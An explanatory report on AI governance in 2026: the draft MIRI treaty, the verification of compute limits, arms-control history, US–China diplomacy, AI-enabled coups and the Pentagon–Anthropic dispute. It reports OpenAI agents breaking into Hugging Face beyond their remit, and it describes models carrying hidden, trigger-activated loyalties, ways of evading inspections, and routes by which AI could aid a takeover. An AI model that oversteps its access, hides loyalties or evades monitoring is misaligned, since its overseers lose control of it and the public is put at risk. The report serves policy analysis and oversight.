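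Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. Testing specific claims gives clearer results than testing a general promise to act responsibly, which is almost impossible to disprove. For example, a single log entry could disprove the claim that no model had attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

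A developer could still leave its worst weakness out of its claims, perhaps unknowingly. Evaluators therefore need time to follow their own suspicions, and they don't have enough staff for that now. METR's investigation of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Checking every frontier developer continuously would take many times as much work, and evaluators would have to compete with developers for the same small group of experts.

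## International agreements and how compliance could be checked

An evaluator in OpenAI's offices can't see what DeepSeek is training in Hangzhou, and an American regulator can't order DeepSeek to stop. Governments would need an agreement to oversee AI companies across borders, and each would want a way to check that the others were complying.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A country that restrains only its own AI companies is still exposed to risks from companies in other countries. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the internet, and they could have done so just as easily from another country.

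A country that pauses alone may also lose its lead, and even a joint American and Chinese pause might not hold for long. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, expect the next-closest developer to catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforces the ban elsewhere. Those years would allow a good deal of safety research, but Scher and colleagues think the research needed might take decades.

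Leads in AI development now last only months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that national law might be enough for a while if American companies were far ahead and export controls and very strong security kept them there. The US government could then govern frontier AI development by regulating a few domestic firms.

### What the draft treaty would limit

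The draft gives most of the power to the United States and China, the first members of its council. They would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries could join and suggest changes, but amendments would bind them without their consent. This arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in AI, but it would be hard to persuade India or France to accept it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as its territory. Taiwan could take part through a side agreement, as it already does with nuclear inspectors.

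The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, because people have already downloaded many models that exceed the 10²⁴ limit and nobody can take them back.

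The treaty would also limit unmonitored hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The owner could still use them for permitted work. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, because they could easily be repaired in secret.

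Limits on chips alone would not stay effective, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A developer could then train it without permission on 16 chips in about a week.

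The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and improved AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. American law treats some nuclear weapons research as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

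Governments wouldn't have to accept all this at once. In the draft's sequence, the United States and China start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres every year, and warn each other before large training runs. They accept binding limits after testing inspection methods on each other. Arms control has usually developed gradually, but in the meantime algorithms would keep improving and more chips would go missing.

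### Finding the chips

Chips are much easier to control than software because nobody can copy them over the internet. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

The largest clusters of chips are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues. The third column scales them up to 10²⁶ operations, where California's law begins to apply.

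| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | When authorities would register it | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 | Little or none |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Second year | Little or none |

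The draft is inconsistent about when the smallest clusters must be registered. One article gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the timeline in an appendix has the last of the smallest ones being registered in the second year.

Owners would have to declare their chips, and inspectors could look for undeclared ones by comparing the declarations with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records for the past few years. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from an ordinary supplier. But sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could exceed the treaty's limit in three hours. China also makes some AI chips of its own, and its government would control the sales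 records for those.

Satellites can spot a big data centre by its heat, substation and transmission lines. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A government could hide that demand by putting the chips in an old aluminium smelter, so inspectors would have to visit smelters as well. It could also split the chips among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to jointly carry out a large training run. They think inspectors should focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret buildings are harder to find.

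### Checking what known chips are doing

Most AI chips would keep running existing models for customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish that from training a new model. One way is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that are training a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot mostly sends text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. This needs physical access but only minor changes to existing technology. It would not stop a small training run inside one group, and researchers might invent training methods that need less communication between chips.

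Data centres could also log what each chip did, so that inspectors could work out whether enough chip time was unaccounted for to allow a prohibited training run. Inspectors would check the logs by repeating some of the recorded work. They would need a computing facility that both governments trusted not to leak their secrets, and that trust would be hard to establish between governments that spy on each other.

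Monitoring devices could replace some of the inspectors. Cameras and power meters are simple, but power use alone probably can't distinguish training from other work if the owner is trying to disguise the training. A chip could report its location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop devices that could withstand a competent government. Until then the treaty would rely on inspectors at the site, and chips whose work they couldn't verify would have to stay off.

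A harder problem is that a country could break the agreement without training anything. It could use an existing model to do forbidden research, which an inspector might mistake for answering customers' questions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably weren't good enough at research for this to matter much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they were good enough by October 2026. Inspectors under a treaty signed now would have to check what models were being used for, which is much more intrusive and would mean reading a lot of private material.

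### Research that needs little compute

Some of the most useful AI research needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations required less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

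Such researchers would still have trouble knowing which of their ideas worked. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full benefit only at large scale. To find out, the researchers would need a larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. But a country could collect untested ideas for years, then leave the treaty and try them all at once.

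Inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Scher lists 28 ways to track them or support that tracking, including resident auditors, AI systems that check a company's code for forbidden work, and sting operations.

Intelligence agencies could look for hidden chip rentals, or for well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But a small team can avoid attention by continuing to publish dull papers, and an agency is unlikely to notice when a young, unknown researcher stops publishing.

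Interviews with researchers are another source of evidence. The draft would let a researcher's own government sit in to prevent mistreatment by foreign officials, but its presence would probably discourage the researcher from admitting to violations. Lie detectors aren't reliable enough to prove whether someone is lying, though a suspicious result could justify further investigation.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but leaves open whether to pay them. Neither measure will help if a project's staff all believe in it or can't leave the country.

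Making the research a crime would probably deter most people from doing it. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former rate, the hundredfold reduction in compute would take about 42 years instead of four. This estimate assumes that people still do the research, but AI systems are starting to do it instead. They can be copied easily and don't have families who might want asylum. On the other hand, few people would object if inspectors read everything these systems wrote.

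### The odds of catching a secret project

Suppose inspectors visit a fifth of a country's sites each month, chosen at random, and a visit to the guilty site reveals the violation 80% of the time. The chance of catching the project in any one month is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The chance of catching it within n months is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ

Inspectors have an 88% chance of catching a project that lasts 12 months and a 41% chance of catching one that lasts three months. To catch the shorter project 90% of the time, they would have to visit about two-thirds of all sites every month.

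The formula assumes that the site of the violation is on the inspectors' list. If there is a 30% chance that it isn't, the figures fall to 61% and 29%. The formula also assumes that visits are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 80% means that a single visit always exposes four projects in five, while the fifth is too well hidden for any visit to find. The chance of catching a 12-month project is then 75%, and extra visits cannot raise it above 80%.

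Training runs can also be short. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips takes 12 days, and monthly visits on this schedule would catch it only about 6% of the time. That is a good reason for the draft to require continuous monitoring at declared sites. Occasional visits are better suited to places that aren't supposed to contain AI chips.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of those places, which one country requests because it suspects another. It allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country. At that rate, inspectors could visit a fifth of a country's suspicious sites every month only if it had about eight of them.

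A worse weakness is that the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Scher notes that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention. The power to request one may deter cheating without being used, but nobody has tested whether a powerful country would let the inspectors in.

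### What happens after a violation

Under the draft, a country that suspects a violation can demand an explanation. The accused country must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Here too, neither the United States nor China is likely to vote for penalties against itself.

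As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence in any country, whether or not it had joined the treaty. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council would review each attack. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a war that killed more people than most of the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent.

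Between those two countries, the most credible punishment for cheating is probably that the other would start building too. This threat is weak if the cheat already has a long lead. A country could even break the treaty openly by throwing out the inspectors and restarting its declared data centres. With 100,000 chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, and the time allowed for an explanation is nearly half of that.

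Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would prevent a quick return to AI development, since a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But the world would also lose the useful work that the chips do. Scher and colleagues mention a less drastic option, in which each side installs switches that let it permanently disable the other's chips. Generals in both countries would worry that someone could hack the switches.

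The pressure on outsiders is mainly commercial. Members couldn't sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, but could sell chips to each other fairly freely. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a country without suppliers would fall behind. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters under supervision. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons.

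### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its declared nuclear material. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all the declared material accounted for. Their findings were correct, but Iraq was also trying to make a bomb with material it hadn't declared. It did some of this work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit.

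After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had given up after the Second World War. Foreign experts had mostly been looking for newer methods. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way if inspectors looked only for large clusters of Nvidia chips while someone tried a different approach.

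In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare much more of their nuclear industry. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and swab surfaces. Countries can choose whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Swabs are very useful because uranium particles can stay on a wall for years after someone has cleaned it. Inspectors checking AI development wouldn't have this advantage, since a deleted training run may leave no trace in the building.

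Iraq also shows what can happen when a government doesn't believe the inspectors. In March 2003, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month, citing intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. The draft treaty would let any member attack on "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, with a review only afterwards.

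### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian research on medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

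Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The best evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people. If the number was about 30,000, they worked for roughly 420,000 person-years between 1975 and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989. If he is counted as the first insider to reveal the programme's true scale, a secret AI project with 500 equally loyal staff would have about a 0.1% chance each year of a similar disclosure. AI researchers today travel more and can send a message more easily than Soviet biologists could, but even a chance a hundred times as high would be only about 11% a year. A secret project therefore won't necessarily leak just because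 many people know about it.

Inspections might not have caught the Soviet germ weapons programme, since a factory that makes vaccines looks a lot like one that makes germ weapons. Permitted and forbidden AI research can look even more alike. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. Governments could raise the same objections to inspecting AI companies' code.

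Arms control has worked better when the forbidden things were large and easy to count. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, although they had little reason to trust each other. The treaty later collapsed after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Large clusters of AI chips are also big and easy to count, but algorithms, like germs, are not.

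### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

The Hugging Face incident brought AI to the centre of the UN General Assembly in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were worried because they had found three conditions for losing control in a real system: a goal its developers hadn't intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it to. They didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they didn't treat uncertainty about it as reassuring either. They suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, a term governments use when discussing war.

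The declaration led by Finland and Norway, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came out on the same day, 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

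Aguirre counted 22 countries behind the declaration, but the 22 signatures on the original text come from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Neither the United States nor China took part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). The signatories have some power, since they include the Netherlands, which can decide where ASML sells its machines, but they committed only to exploring an institution.

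The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading American developers, briefed the Security Council on Wednesday with Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better reporting of incidents, which was more coordination than the American government would accept.

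Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The next round of talks was due by November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings about AI threats before the summit.

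A hotline can help keep a frightened government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If escaped American agents started breaking into Chinese power stations, a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation. But the caller can report only what the government knows, and OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A hotline also can't verify that either side is telling the truth. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

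In a hopeful precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. But they had been negotiating over tests for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened them badly. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them.

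In November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The promises are sensible, but they resemble the ones companies had already made at the White House in September.

### Whether rivals could trust the system enough to join

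People who think a treaty could work don't claim that inspections would catch everything. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they wanted to badly enough, because access can make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre can check which chips are there, even if the chips can't report their own location. Sceptics doubt that either side would allow so much access, particularly to military data centres, or believe what the other chose to show it.

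Suppose US officials think there is a 20% chance that China has a secret project. In the earlier example, inspections have an 88% chance of catching a 12-month project, so a year without any discovery should lower the officials' estimate to about 3%. If there is a 30% chance that a secret site would be missing from the inspectors' list, the estimate falls only to about 9%. An American president might find 9% alarming, but it is far lower than the chance that China is trying to build more powerful AI if there is no treaty, which is close to 100%.

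Inspections also have to make cheating a bad bet. Let d be the chance of being caught in time, G the gain from a successful secret project and P the penalty. Cheating pays when:

(1 − d) × G > d × P

If the chance of detection (d) is 88%, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is at least about seven times the penalty. That threshold falls to 70% of the penalty if d is 41%. Many leaders would value sole control of a superintelligence at far more than seven times the harm from sanctions, so even an 88% chance of detection might not deter them.

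Scher and colleagues reply that the gain is an illusion, because a superintelligence built in secret would probably kill its builders too. A leader who believes this has no reason to cheat, even without inspectors. In the earlier calculation with a 10% risk of catastrophe, building superintelligence was worth no more than never building it. The better leaders understand such a risk, the less a treaty has to rely on catching them. But each side would also need to know what the other side's leaders believed, and speeches are poor evidence of that, because a government can call for human control of AI and still want to be the first to build a superintelligence. At the time of the September summit, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

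Two governments could run drills to test how well inspections work before either gave anything up. Each could hide 30 small clusters of chips on its own territory and challenge the other to find them with the powers a treaty would provide. If the inspectors found only 12, both governments would know not to rely on inspections yet, and engineers would learn from the failures what to work on.

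## Limits on the governments and companies that would hold the power

If a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted worked perfectly, only a few guarded data centres in the world could train a frontier model, and the people who ran them would have no competitors. Many guardrails against accidents and misuse have a similar side effect, because they work by reducing the number of people who can use a dangerous system.

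This has already happened on a small scale. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, for defensive security work, and it later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency soon began using it, according to news reports cited in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Restricting access gave a spy agency a tool that most of the people it might spy on didn't have, though it is sensible to keep such a model away from criminals.

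### Orders that need many people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that rulers' dependence on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce is an important protection against tyranny. That workforce includes people outside the government, whose resistance could make a coup less profitable. Obedient AI could remove this protection without any change in the law.

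Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that wrecks it. The chance that nobody wrecks it is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. Using thousands of copies of one model instead of a single copy would hardly lower that figure, because nearly all the copies would respond to the same order in the same way.

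People don't decide independently either, and a determined government can often replace those who refuse. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government jailed him and found other commanders who would do it.

An official's refusal to carry out an order can alert the public even if someone else then carries it out. In October 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that night, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency within ten months. If an AI system had quietly carried out the order, there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

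### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power.

A head of state could openly insist that the army's AI obey one person rather than the law, and a chief executive could do the same with a company's AI workforce. A coup wouldn't require AI to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces didn't intervene.

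The first remedy is a published set of rules about whom a model obeys and what it refuses to do. Developers already publish such rules for their chatbots, but they also need to cover the versions governments use. Anthropic's policy for military customers, for instance, had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. Courts and legislatures would have to enforce the rules. For example, a legislature can refuse to fund a robot army that is personally loyal to the president.

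An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could also train a model to serve them in secret. The model would behave normally until it received a signal. If it helped to build its successors, it could pass on its loyalty, and one act of sabotage could reach military systems years later. Published rules don't help much because the model would appear to follow them.

Independent inspectors would have to look for hidden loyalties in the training data and inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could question the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, did not. This result is encouraging for inspectors with full access, although a conspirator with a year to prepare might hide a loyalty much better. Developers could also require people from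 separate teams to approve every change to a model's training, so that nobody could insert a loyalty alone.

The third route doesn't require a disloyal model. If a company's best system is months ahead of anything else, its leaders could use it to plan a takeover, break into networks or design weapons before anyone could build defences. Sharing access would reduce this advantage. The company could give legislators' investigators and outside evaluators access on the same day as its executives, without releasing the model to the public, where criminals could use it.

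The most dangerous uses could also require approval from several parties. But joint approval works only if the approvers are independent. At American missile silos, no officer can launch a missile alone, yet the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A committee that approves uses of AI would have the same weakness if one person could dismiss all its members.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a human coup plot would make it easier for AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. Measures that stop a human coup would therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

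### Whether a government's AI should refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents in sensitive government jobs should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it seemed likely to get their bosses into trouble. Human officials have another reason to obey the law, because they could go to prison themselves.

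In one example, a warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI, because the AI isn't a legal person, the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and some states are immune from such claims.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if officials first prove, by a specified test, that the agents would follow the law. The test would have to establish that an agent behaves as well when nobody is watching, and that no secret phrase can make it willing to break the law. The law would also have to give AI agents duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*,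 looks for a precedent in Spain, whose law recognises entities without legal personality.

Someone still has to decide what is unlawful, and O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several possibilities:

- **The AI itself** might reach eccentric conclusions about the law and act on them throughout the government.
- **A prediction of what a court would decide** ties the AI to human judges, but many questions about presidential power never reach a court. The AI would also have to ignore the chance that someone might bribe the judge or get a pardon.
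- **The president** can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. In 2002, those lawyers approved the CIA's use of waterboarding.
- **A single judge** could change how every government agent behaved with one mistaken ruling. The researchers suggest a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Relying on the president's interpretation of the law would remove the protection whenever the president was the one breaking it. A random panel is better, but it would be slow if it had to consider every doubtful order. Many of the orders that matter most in a coup, such as arresting the opposition's leader to prevent an election, are illegal on almost any reading of the law. A legislature could agree on a short list of such orders for AI to refuse. In harder cases, the AI could carry out orders that are easy to reverse and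 hold the rest until the panel ruled.

An AI can be trained to refuse orders and still remain under human control if it can decline to act but never resists people who want to switch it off or retrain it. But a leader whose order is refused could retrain the AI until it obeys. The protection therefore depends on who can approve retraining, and that shouldn't be the person who gave the order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

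The company that supplies an AI system can also refuse to allow certain uses of it. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on those two. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed accounts of people's lives.

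Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent because they implied that Claude was both too risky to use and essential.

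Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The department then excluded Anthropic under two laws, which led to cases in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining reason for the exclusion was that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin noted that on 2 March an official had described Anthropic as a hostile company and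 an "unacceptable" threat, then written to Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The table compares Lin's ruling with that decision, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Issue | California court, August | Washington appeals court, September |
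|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on national security systems | A broader 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No; it objected to the company's refusal of a contract term |
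| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, because the government could hear it afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands |

The rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. An AI official trying to predict whether the exclusions were lawful would have had the same difficulty determining the government's motive.

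The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

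### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that if Anthropic decides what counts as mass surveillance, a private company is making a decision that would normally belong to elected officials and courts. Voters can't remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. The argument also has a practical side. A defence official said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which would be a terrible arrangement in a battle.

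Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't alter or shut down a model the department was already using. But as the appeals court pointed out, the department will need newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

These are good reasons for the department to buy its AI elsewhere. Nobody disputed that it could, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's best argument is that the government went much further and tried to make an example of the company for saying no. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In her dissent from the appeals ruling, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

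"All lawful uses" also provides less protection than it seems to. The executive branch often decides for itself what the law allows in secret military and intelligence work, and few of those decisions reach a judge. Congress could address both sides' main complaint by passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. Elected officials would then set the limits, and the government couldn't avoid them by changing suppliers.

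Anthropic's contract with the department would have done little to stop a coup. A government willing to overthrow the constitution would also be willing to break a contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits.

### One project or several competitors

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Competition makes it harder for one company to hold power over a government, but it also helps the government find a company that won't refuse.

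A single national or international project could avoid a race, pause without losing its lead, and spend more on guarding one set of models. But its leaders would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. If there were several developers, one might notice a hidden loyalty in another's models or build a defence against a new weapon.

Suppose five competing developers each have an independent 4% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, while one careful project has a 2% chance. Suppose also that the chance of someone using AI to seize power is 3% with five developers and 15% with one project. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one of them happening is:

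Five developers: 1 − (0.96⁵ × 0.97) = 20.9%

One project: 1 − (0.98 × 0.85) = 16.7%

The single project is safer on these invented figures, but it would be more dangerous if its chance of a seizure of power were above about 19%. If limits on its leaders cut that chance to 5%, the total risk would fall to about 7%. In this example, good limits on a single project reduce the risk by more than choosing one project instead of five does.

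A national project would be hard to limit, because the government running it would also control the police, the army and many of the inspectors. An international project could divide control among governments that don't trust each other. Each could have its own staff on site and hold one of several keys needed to run or retrain the most capable models. A government could then secretly change a model's loyalties only if the others missed it or helped.

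Disagreements among members would slow the project down. Governments signed the agreement to build ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, in 2006, and its managers now expect research to start in 2034. Delay is partly an advantage for people who want superintelligence to arrive slowly, but an impatient member might leave and build its own. Two governments could also agree to share power at everyone else's expense, so countries outside the project would need access to its inspectors' findings and some say in its decisions.

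### Signs that the limits work

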